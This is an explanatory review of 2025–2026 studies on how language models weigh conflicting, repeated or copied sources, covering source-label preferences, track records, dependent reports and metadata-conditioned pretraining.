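Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two conflicting sentences in collections of news articles. For example, one sentence might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of the invented band Cinderfax, and the other might name John Ashwren. The researchers then asked 12 models who the vocalist was.

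With about 1,000 words of text, the models almost always gave one name and left out the other. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, did so in all 2,400 queries. This was largely because the prompt told models to answer with only the full name. Without this instruction, GPT-5.2 still gave both names in only 1,113 of 3,000 answers (37%). The researchers also set reasoning models to their lowest effort. They cite earlier work in which leading models were told to look for contradictions and reasoned step by step, and found about 60% of those that researchers had planted. A model may therefore leave out a conflict that it could have found if the user had asked about it.

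The language of a claim also decided the answer in about a tenth of cases at most. The researchers identified these cases by presenting each conflict twice, with the languages of the two sentences swapped. In these cases, claims in Russian usually lost to claims in Chinese, English, German or Turkish. The researchers took all the articles from the same English-language outlets and machine-translated them, so a claim's language was no evidence of its accuracy.

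*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting passages. On questions with one correct answer, the highest accuracy was 68.0% for conflicts about time, 61.5% for misinformation and 44.3% for conflicts that required several steps of inference. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 19.5% and 27.5% on these three types, although probes could detect most kinds of conflict in its activations.

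These scores show little about how models weigh sources. Some of the misinformation consisted of false passages that GPT-5 wrote in the style of scientific abstracts, with citations, so a reader would have to judge the claims mainly by their content. For questions with several legitimate answers, the study scored summaries on how evenly they drew on the passages. An even summary is appropriate only when the passages deserve equal weight, whereas a test of reliability needs sources that deserve different weights.

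### Which labels models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models 7,440 conflicts about invented people, buildings, organizations and other entities. In one example, two tables describe a woman named Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth, which is 14 August 1987 according to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and 15 October 1986 according to a social media user. Using tables removes differences in writing style. The sources are invented too, so the only information a model has about each one is its type.

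A model may lean towards one date before it sees any source, so the researchers first show it the tables without labels. They measure a model's preference for the source of answer A as

P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

If the labels raise the probability of the registry's date from 0.50 to 0.70, the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Many of the models also favoured a table because of its position, either first or second, so the researchers ran every conflict in both orders.

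All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". In the models' combined ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference for larger newspapers disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to a large number. Academic titles, age and gender had weak effects.

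Some of this is sensible, since a civil registry records births and should be more reliable about a birth date than a stranger on social media. Popularity is weaker evidence of reliability, because a newspaper can have many readers without checking its facts.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models favored the same source as in their answers about the conflicts, but more strongly. In 38, they showed a significant preference for the other source. A model's stated view of two sources therefore imperfectly predicts which one its answers will follow.

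Adding the option "Can't be answered" made little difference to most models. Two unlabelled tables give no reason to prefer either date, but only Qwen2.5 32B gave this option an average probability above 50%. The three OLMo 2 models gave it about 1% or less, so their answers don't reflect how uncertain they should be.

### Majority or repetition

Schuster and colleagues next set a claim from one government agency against a social media claim that appeared more than once. Models might follow the repeated claim because more people support it, or because they have a repetition bias, a tendency to favour repeated claims even when the repetition adds no evidence. Three versions of the prompt separate these explanations. The last column shows the average change in the models' preferences under each version, compared with a prompt that set one user against one agency.

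| Support for the social media claim | People | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 points |

A second person who checked the date independently would add some evidence, however the prompt is laid out, so the first two versions should have about the same effect and the third should have none. Instead, the shift depended mainly on how many times the text appeared. All 13 models came to favour the social media claim when its table appeared twice, even if the same user had supplied both copies, and they kept favouring the government when two users shared one table. A suspicion that the two users had copied each other would not explain why the first two versions differed, because it applies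 equally to both.

Most models favoured an unlabelled table that appeared twice over a single table from a named source. This preference was stronger when neither table had a source, so the labels had some influence.

The researchers then added a warning to the prompt, instructing the model to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility before deciding. The warning ended, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It weakened the bias in every model family, but only Llama-3.1-70B returned to the ranking it had shown without repetition.

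One reason may be that the models had no chance to do what the warning asked. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, so a model couldn't write down an assessment of the sources before choosing. The result shows that a warning is not enough for models that answer immediately, but leaves open how well a reasoning model would follow it. Fine-tuning one small model reduced the bias much further, as described with the other training methods.

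### Exchanging two track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, indicated each source's reliability with a track record rather than an impressive name. They wrote 500 invented scenarios and tested 13 models on each. In one scenario, two sources disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt also describes eight earlier reports by each source and what a trusted check later found. One source was right seven times out of eight and the other four times. A second version of the prompt swaps the two track records and leaves everything else unchanged.

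If the two cabinets start out equally likely, the Bayesian rule favors the better source's answer, which is the upper cabinet in the first version and the lower cabinet in the second. Taking the records at face value, the better source has a reliability of 7/8, so its report multiplies the odds of its answer by 7. The other source has a reliability of 1/2, so its report has no effect. Zhang and colleagues measure how much more often a model chooses the second source's answer when the records are exchanged. A reader who always picked the likelier answer would score 100 points, and one who ignored the records would score zero.

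The researchers asked the models in a separate request which source had the better record. The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios. All columns except the first show changes in the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Exchanging the records | Separate observations | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
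| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the source with the better record, but swapping the records had no effect on its answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was equally good at identifying the better source, and it changed its answer every time the records were swapped. Failure to compare the records can't explain the low scores, because the effect was still 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source in both versions.

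The Qwen models ranked sources with unequal records almost perfectly, but they extracted less from the histories than that ranking implies. When both sources had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never recognized the tie and Qwen3.8-27B rarely did, while GPT-6 Sol recognized 99% of ties. In a follow-up test, Qwen3.8-27B gave both sources' exact scores correctly in only 36.2% of cases.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model reasoned badly, because each scenario also includes a trusted record of the situation earlier in the day. A reader who thought the odds against the binder having moved were more than 7 to 1 could reasonably keep the earlier answer in both versions, so Zhang and colleagues don't mark either answer as correct. But the record doesn't justify the effect of text order, because a paragraph's position isn't evidence of where the binder is. Qwen3.5-27B was 43.7 points less likely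 to choose an answer when the evidence for it came first in the prompt.

The Qwen models answered without a reasoning stage, while models that the researchers ran through an online service, including GPT-6 Sol, used the provider's settings. Some of the difference between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may therefore come from whether the models could reason before answering.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss these differences. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both answered every question correctly when the researchers added a trusted check made at the time in question.

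### Separate observations

The same scenarios test whether models consider if agreeing messages are independent. The two messages either pass on the same observation or come from separate ones. GPT-5.4 was 70.2 points more likely to choose the reported answer when the observations were separate, while GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by only 0.7 points.

GPT-6 Sol's low figure is compatible with good judgement. In half of these scenarios, both sources had been right four times out of eight, so judging by their records, even two observations would not count as evidence. In the other half, both had been right seven times out of eight, so one observation could be enough to settle the choice, and a second would increase the reader's confidence without changing the answer. GPT-6 Sol's choices did depend on the records, moving by 94.3 points when both sources had seven correct reports instead of four.

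GPT-5.4's high figure is harder to defend. If separate observations mattered only when the sources were reliable, they could change at most half of the choices, or 50 points on average. The average effect was 70.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, so both models also responded to separate observations from sources that had done no better than a coin toss. Those sources' records give no reason to trust them, though a reader might have other grounds for doing so.

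A second set of prompts added support for a claim step by step. When one speaker repeated a report, Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 2.0 points. A second speaker passing on the same observation added 5.7 points, and replacing that message with one based on a separate observation added 58.7. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern. These results are much closer to the standard than those of Schuster and colleagues, probably in part because the prompts state which observation each message came from, whereas with Sarah Kim's date of birth a model had only the usernames to use as evidence. Oddly, GPT-6 Sol became 23.0 points less likely to choose a claim in the second set of prompts when the same speaker repeated it, though it did respond to a separate observation, by 42.3 points.

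### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Changing the prompt might help a model that can identify the better source but doesn't use that information. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios, inserting text with no new evidence just before the question. The table shows how exchanging the records affected the two larger models.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
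|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 25.6 points | 13.6 points |
| The same facts, organized by source | 25.2 points | 17.8 points |
| The organized facts and a weighting rule | 64.4 points | 65.0 points |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. It did not include a preferred answer. Restating the facts helped both models, organizing them had no clear further effect, and the rule had the largest effect. The models could evidently use the records, but without the rule they seldom used them to choose between the answers.

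The gain from the rule partly measures how well the models follow instructions. Someone who had to be told that a source's record matters would not count as a good judge of testimony, although the result is still useful to a developer who controls the prompt. GPT-6 Sol also did better without the rule than either Qwen model did with it. The rule did not work for Qwen3.5-9B, where the effect of exchanging the records never exceeded 0.6 points, even though the rule made this model respond more strongly to separate observations.

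Schuster and colleagues' warning worked less well, but it had to overcome a bias that a second copy of the text had created. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, each side has one report, so repetition favours neither answer.

### Encyclopedias against fan fiction

Models in an earlier benchmark could also recognize good sources without relying on them. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used GPT-4o to write articles about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Some articles imitated *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site, and others were rambling documents with no named source. Every test prompt included an instruction to ignore untrustworthy material.

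The first task gave the model a question, such as the size of an agency's budget, with one unreliable document that contained an answer and 15 irrelevant ones. The correct response was some form of "I don't know." GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, repeated the unreliable figure in more than 99% of cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37% of cases when the document came from 4chan, 47% when it had no named source and 71% when it was fan fiction.

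Models did far better in the second task, which added a reliable document with a slightly different figure. GPT-4o failed to give the reliable figure in 10% to 34% of cases, depending on the pair of sources. For o3, the rate was 8% or less in every pairing but one. A possible explanation is that models can tell which of two sources is more reliable, as the second task requires, but are poor at judging when their only source, such as fan fiction, is too unreliable to use, as the first requires.

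In the third task, models wrote a summary from two documents that contained different facts. In one reasoning trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction is "not a factual source", but still drafted a vague sentence about grants, which only the fan fiction had mentioned. Its finished summary named the fictional grant programme. When the unreliable document was fan fiction, the unreliable fact appeared in 7% to 25% of Gemini's summaries and 49% to 56% of o3's.

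The scoring of the second task is open to question because it counts an answer as wrong if it gives both figures, and a careful reader may want to report a disagreement even when one source is clearly better. Answering "I don't know" also counts as an error. In a version with real news articles, Gemini did this 22% of the time. In one case, its response rated Reuters as more trustworthy than the other source but didn't choose between the colours reported for Colin Powell's shirt. The response failed to apply its own assessment of the sources, but this is a milder failure than repeating the worse source's claim.

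These models date from 2025 or earlier, and at least one newer model, GPT-6 Sol, can act consistently on a track record. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family, but reasoning models generally did better than others. The advantage of reasoning models fits the suspicion that some failures in the 2026 studies come from making models answer immediately.

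### A preference for labels and the use of a record

Any test that rewards a model for following government agencies over private individuals assumes that the agencies are more reliable. Schuster and colleagues, however, write that no "perfect, context-free source hierarchy" exists. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution. They also note that institutions often reproduce inequalities of race and gender, and that individuals from marginalized groups may then be more credible than the official account. The best source also depends on the subject. In a 1951 experiment, Americans considered the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, an individual, more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, an institution.

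The objection is a good reason not to treat the ranking of government above newspapers and newspapers above individuals as a score. It does not apply to the finding about repetition, because one user posting the same table twice adds no evidence under any ranking. Ahdritz and Kleiman limit the problem by making their strictest demands only about fiction and documents with no named source. They accept that the trustworthiness of other sources is subjective and depends on context.

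Using a source's track record avoids the need for an agreed ranking of sources, since anyone can count how many of its earlier reports proved correct. The count isn't entirely neutral, because someone has to choose which reports to check and decide what is true. None of the three studies tested whether models trust a source more on some subjects than on others, for example by giving a source a good record on storage cabinets and then asking about medicine.

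A preference for official labels and the use of a track record are therefore different abilities, and a model could have one without the other. A careful reader would combine them. Suppose a source's label suggests a reliability of *r*₀, and the reader gives that impression as much weight as *m* checked reports. If *c* of the source's *n* earlier reports were correct, a simple estimate of its reliability is

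*r* = (*mr*₀ + *c*) / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose a registry's label implies a reliability of 0.9 and a social media user's label implies 0.6, with each label counting as much as 20 past reports (*m* = 20). If the registry was right in four of eight earlier reports and the user in seven of eight, the estimates are 0.79 for the registry and 0.68 for the user, so the registry deserves more trust. With the same success rates over 80 reports, the estimates would be 0.58 and 0.82, and the user would deserve more. In both cases, a model that used only the labels would follow the registry, and one that used only the track records would follow the user.

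## Tests of whether models discount copied reports

People often treat copied reports as extra evidence. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had participants read news articles that mostly agreed on a forecast, such as whether Japan's economy would improve. The agreeing articles each cited a different primary source for some participants and all cited the same one for others. Both groups were about equally confident in the forecast, even when participants had just said that several independent sources were more believable than one.

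Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, noisy estimate of it. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. These participants knew how the averages worked, so they could recover the original estimates. Suppose A gives 100 and B, C and D each give 60. A participant in the second group sees 100, 80, 80 and 80. Averaging those numbers gives 85, while averaging the original estimates gives 70.

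Many participants averaged the messages, which gives A's estimate too much weight, but others got the calculation right. Most participants had the mathematical skill to do it, and drawing their attention to the original estimates greatly improved their answers. Tests of language models have found a similar gap between what a model can calculate and what it does unprompted.

### Exact weights for dependent reports

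In November 2026, Shao and colleagues published a test in which the correct weight of every report is known. A program generates small artificial worlds, each with a hidden state of 0 or 1. Each of two sources has a value that matches the state with probability *a*, independently of the other source. Each source then issues three reports, and each report misstates the source's value with probability *e*. A single report is therefore correct with probability

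*r* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The researchers held this reliability at 0.65 and changed *a* and *e* together to vary the dependence, δ, which is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. When δ is 0, the reports err independently even though they share a source. When δ is 1, every report repeats the source's value exactly, so all three are right or all three wrong.

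If all three reports from one source favour the same state, they multiply its odds by

[*a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³] / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *ae*³]

Dividing the logarithm of this ratio by ln(0.65/0.35), the log-odds from one report, gives their value in independent reports.

| Dependence (δ) | *a* | *e* | Value of three agreeing reports | Probability of the state, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
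| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 1.702 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 1.274 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

Agreeing reports from one source lose most of their added value even at low dependence. At a dependence of 0.3, the second report is worth 0.527 of an independent one and the third only 0.176, so three reports are worth 1.703 in total. Clemen and Winkler's formula for numerical estimates gives a slightly higher total of 1.875. If a source's reports split two to one, together they are worth exactly one report for the majority's answer at any dependence below 1.

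Each prompt listed six reports and their sources, gave the starting probability and the values of *a*, *e*, *r* and δ, and asked for the probability that the state was 1. Four commercial models answered questions about 2,976 worlds.

Without any advice about double counting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 worlds, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975. Both models treated a paraphrase of an earlier report almost exactly like a verbatim copy.

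Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, gave three agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence (3.908, 2.640, 2.177 and 2.914, in the order of the table). At full dependence, it treated one source's three identical reports almost like three independent ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight. It repeated the starting probability in 53% of its answers, and at the two middle levels it gave three agreeing reports less weight than one report deserves.

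Opus and Sol used a reasoning stage before answering, while Haiku and Luna had theirs turned off, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of this setting. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer. In a later run on 998 worlds, prompting it to write only the answer reduced its count of near-exact probabilities from 375 to 75. Two open models under the same restriction, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, also overcounted heavily. At full dependence, they gave three agreeing reports the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively.

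### Why counting each source once can make answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is correct when the later reports are copies, but it discards evidence when they are not.

Suppose δ is 0, the two states start out equally likely, and all six reports favour state 1. The correct probability is 0.976, but using only one report from each source gives 0.775. Opus and Sol followed the instruction to use one report per source in all 744 worlds with δ at 0. This raised their mean squared distance from the exact probability from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

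The researchers could calculate the error from each rule without testing any model. The table shows this error as the mean squared distance from the exact probability for a reader who applies the rule perfectly.

| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all six reports as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Use each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
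| Use each source's majority answer | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

At the two lower levels, using the earliest report does worse than ignoring dependence, partly because the earliest report may be the one that disagrees with the other two. Counting each source's majority answer once avoids this problem and does much better.

How much an instruction helps also depends on how the model answers without it. Haiku overcounted, so the instruction to use the earliest report reduced its error by 0.0302 at full dependence but increased it by 0.0295 at δ = 0. Luna's error at δ = 0 fell by 0.0140, even though the model rarely followed the instruction. Without the instruction, Luna's answers stayed so close to the starting probability that any prompt that moved them could help.

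A more careful note told the models that copies add nothing, that other reports from a shared source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it reduced Haiku's error at full dependence by only 0.0027, less than a tenth of the improvement from the blunter rule.

Advice about sources may similarly lead models to discount documents that are not copies. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Shao and colleagues cite, compared repeated evidence with separate sources. It found that statements about where documents came from could weaken the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

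Opus and Sol's near-perfect results depended on information that real documents almost never include, such as the probability that a newspaper article is correct or the correlation between its errors and another paper's. In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers withheld *a*, *e* and δ and described the dependence only in words, using four ordered levels. Opus and Sol then came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 and 435 of 998 worlds, compared with all 998 before. No reader could have calculated the exact answer from that description, so the lower accuracy isn't a failure of reasoning. At δ = 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.857 instead of 1.702, which is still a sensible discount. But even this prompt gave the reliability of each report and identified which ones shared a source.

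### Copies in ordinary prompts

Copying is common in news, but readers are rarely told which articles share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matching pairs, they attributed 52 to news agencies, 40 to newspapers with the same owner and 22 to other syndicated material, while 27 were false matches caused by text such as login notices. The true rate of copying is probably higher, because the search left out most of the original collection. The method also missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

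The researchers then gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 such claims. The copies came from different invented outlets unless the heading says otherwise. For the fourth column, the researchers added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies from one outlet | Three copies with the note | Three different wordings |
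|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% | 100% |

A reader who recognized the reports as copies would give three of them no more weight than one. Llama instead responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 to both outlets and repetition. Ten copies persuaded Llama only 44% of the time and phi4 50%, so more copies did not always have more influence. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so repetition did not help them tell the two apart.

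Gemini 2.5 Pro used the information about copying but overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report, but none with the note. A table that listed the shared wire story, without telling the model to treat the reports as one source, reduced acceptance to 1%. The model may have treated any mention of a shared source as a sign that the claim was false. When it was allowed to answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is more reasonable than calling the claims false.

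Removing copied reports before the model reads them avoids relying on the model to discount them. In a test with false claims inserted into real news articles, Metales and colleagues used software to find the copies and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points.

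The layout of a prompt can also change the apparent number of sources. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, took four 40-word passages from a single document and presented them as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points across four small open models and two datasets. In the reverse test, merging passages from four separate documents into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

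Separate records also added headings and other formatting, which may have caused part of this effect. With formatting and length held constant, the changes were smaller, between 0.6 and 13.3 points, but still in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons. The direction was less consistent when the text advertised invented products. Splitting text from one advertising campaign into four records raised the probability of the promoted answer by 27.4 points in Phi-4-mini but lowered it by 4.4 points in Mistral-7B. Reversing the order of the text could also reverse the effect. Search systems routinely divide long documents into shorter passages, so a change in how they do this could alter a model's answer without adding any evidence.

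### Recognizing a common origin without using it

Some models can tell that two documents share an origin and still count them as separate evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical research, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. For the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, the model first received the main report of the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

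GPT-5.5 correctly identified which added report came from an independent study in all ten attempts on each of three medical claims. But when asked in separate requests to combine the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts on each claim. On each of two further claims, it made this error in four out of five attempts without an instruction to group reports by study, and in none with the instruction.

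The main result rests on only three medical claims, because repeating the same prompt mainly shows that a model's answer is stable. It is also a mistake to call a later analysis an independent study, though raising confidence in response to it is not necessarily wrong, since it can contain useful new details.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) examines the same gap using web pages about invented subjects. In one example, several pages give Veramoor's founding date as 1204, but their citations all lead back to an anonymous forum user who was guessing. On 100 such sets of pages, GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 answers, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

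That test doesn't show whether the better models followed the citations or just noticed the forum user's doubts. The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of page sets in neutral language. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citation links, so the pages in one set led back to a single origin and those in the other led back to two independent origins. The table shows results for six of the 12 models. The last column shows how often a model correctly identified the single origin when asked directly.

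| Model | Called the claim established: one origin | Called the claim established: two origins | Identified the single origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% | 100% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 59% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers substantially in response to the links. GPT-4.1 identified the single origin in 91% of cases but still called the claim established in 89%. Opus's 50% for two origins isn't clearly an error, because two unverified sources may not be enough to establish a claim, so the difference between the first two columns is a better measure of whether a model used the citations.

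In a smaller test on 30 sets of pages, GPT-4o-mini still called the claim established in 22 cases when the prompt listed which page cited which. It never did so when the prompt stated the conclusion that followed from those citations.

A summary can also lose information about a shared origin. GPT-4o flagged 97 of the 100 weakly sourced claims when asked about their origins, but when it had to write a summary and answer from that alone, it called 76 of the claims established. When the researchers attached its own verdict about the sources, that number fell to three. But models also followed wrong verdicts. A deliberately weak model's verdicts mistook a shared origin for independent ones on 164 claims, and the models called 159 of them established.

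Consulting several models does not solve the problem if they read the same material. Five AI agents that read the same posts, deciding by majority vote, still accepted more than half of the rumours that the posts did not establish (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*).

### Repetition and the model's existing answer

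A model's response to a report also depends on what it would have answered without it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe this with a simple rule. If a report proposes an answer, the log-odds of that answer against a rival become

*L*<sub>after</sub> = *wL*<sub>before</sub> + φ

where φ is the effect of the report and *w* is the weight of the model's original preference. A Bayesian reader has a *w* of 1. In arithmetic tests, the models' values ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, so they gave their own initial answers too little weight.

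In the earlier example, an independent document supporting the rival answer should have lowered the probability of a learned answer from 0.9 to 0.69. If *w* were 0.4 and the document had the same effect, the probability would fall to 0.38 and the model would wrongly change its answer.

The rule also makes tests with repeated reports harder to interpret. Suppose a model reads two reports in sequence and applies the same *w* to each. The second report adds φ but shrinks the effect of the first to *w*φ, so together they add (1 + *w*)φ. If *w* is 0.4, two reports have 1.4 times the effect of one. This reduction would be the same whether the reports were copied or independent. Kawada and Kellis did find that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Diminishing returns from repetition therefore don't show that a model has recognized copies,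 and a test also needs independent reports for comparison.

Kawada and Kellis found that models more readily adopted answers to which they already assigned a high probability, and that they adopted their own characteristic errors more readily than errors typical of other sources. Copied errors could therefore be especially harmful, because a model that learned an error from a press release may readily accept a retrieved copy of it.

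The study also found that models failed to apply correct judgements in a task that did not involve copied sources. On logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer to be invalid still adopted it between 93% and 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence.

### Why exact arithmetic and repetition bias can coexist

Shao and colleagues' prompts identified which reports belonged together, supplied the numbers and asked for a probability, so the model only had to do a calculation. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, a second copy of a social media table overturned the preference for a government source. There, the model had to notice the repetition, decide what it meant and use that judgement to choose between two answers.

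Differences between the models also explain part of the contrast. The strongest evidence of repetition bias comes from small or older models, many of which answered immediately, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are recent and could reason before answering. None of these experiments gave those two models unlabelled copies in an ordinary question, so it is unclear whether their near-perfect arithmetic would carry over to that setting.

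But a model's general ability can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 responded appropriately to citation links in LaunderBench but miscounted papers from the same trial in the medical test, so a model's success on one task is weak evidence that it will discount shared sources on another. Haiku overcounted even when the prompt gave it all the information it needed, which shows that telling a model about dependence is sometimes not enough.

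Liu and colleagues prove that when two situations produce exactly the same visible text but have different copying histories, no fixed method that uses only the text can identify the history correctly in both. For example, four undated forum posts without links that give 1913 as the year the museum opened could be independent reports or copies of one post, and no reader could tell which from the text alone.

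A reader can still allow for both possibilities. In the museum example, the probability of 1912 was 0.64 if the four posts were independent and 0.86 if three were copies. Suppose the reader initially considers the two cases equally likely. Four posts are much more likely to agree if three are copies, so their agreement is evidence of copying. Combining the two cases with Bayes' theorem gives 1912 a probability of 0.84.

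## Training methods that could bring models closer to the standard

Ordinary training text doesn't show who copied whom, so a model that learns from four forum posts has little chance of learning that three are copies. Developers can add information about sources to the text, remove some of the text, or later train the model on examples of good judgement. Several of these methods began as ways to make training cheaper or to produce citations, so their results don't always apply to conflicts between sources.

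### Keeping the source visible

Web archives store the address of every page, but standard pretraining uses only the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that adds a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" above each document for the first 90% of training. The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the address but not to predict it. The last 10% of training, called the cooldown, uses plain documents because users' questions rarely come with an address. A model trained without the cooldown averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for standard training.

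With the cooldown, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% across ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so MeCo used 33% less data. Of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing conflict because it covers popular myths. MeCo raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training on more data or on filtered text each raised it to 37.8%. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so the remaining difference of 0.7 points is weak evidence that addresses help a model choose between claims.

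The training objective gives little reason to expect more. A model that sees addresses can learn that the town register's pages give 1912 and the forum's give 1913. When a question comes without an address, the prediction with the lowest loss is

P(1912) = Σ P(source) × P(1912 | source)

where P(source) is the source's share of the documents with that wording. With one register page and four posts, the result is 0.20, the same as frequency matching without labels. The cooldown trains the model on exactly this kind of unlabelled text. Addresses might still help indirectly, through the implicit meta-learning that made models internalize claims with a reliable tag more strongly, but this remains a conjecture about MeCo.

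Addresses have a clearer effect when they appear in the question. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 60.9% when the question followed a trivia site's address, 53.6% when it followed the address of the forum 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This is encouraging because a model that can group a source's documents could in principle learn the source's record without knowing its reputation.

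*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared other labels and found that a model given either full addresses or fine-grained quality scores matched, after 60 billion tokens, a baseline trained on 100 billion. Three-level quality scores gave no benefit, and combining fine-grained scores with addresses added nothing by the end of training. The scores estimate a page's educational value, so a well-written textbook passage with a wrong date could score highly. An earlier comparison, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), found that addresses made a model's predictions improve faster during training, while topic and format labels gave better control over its output.

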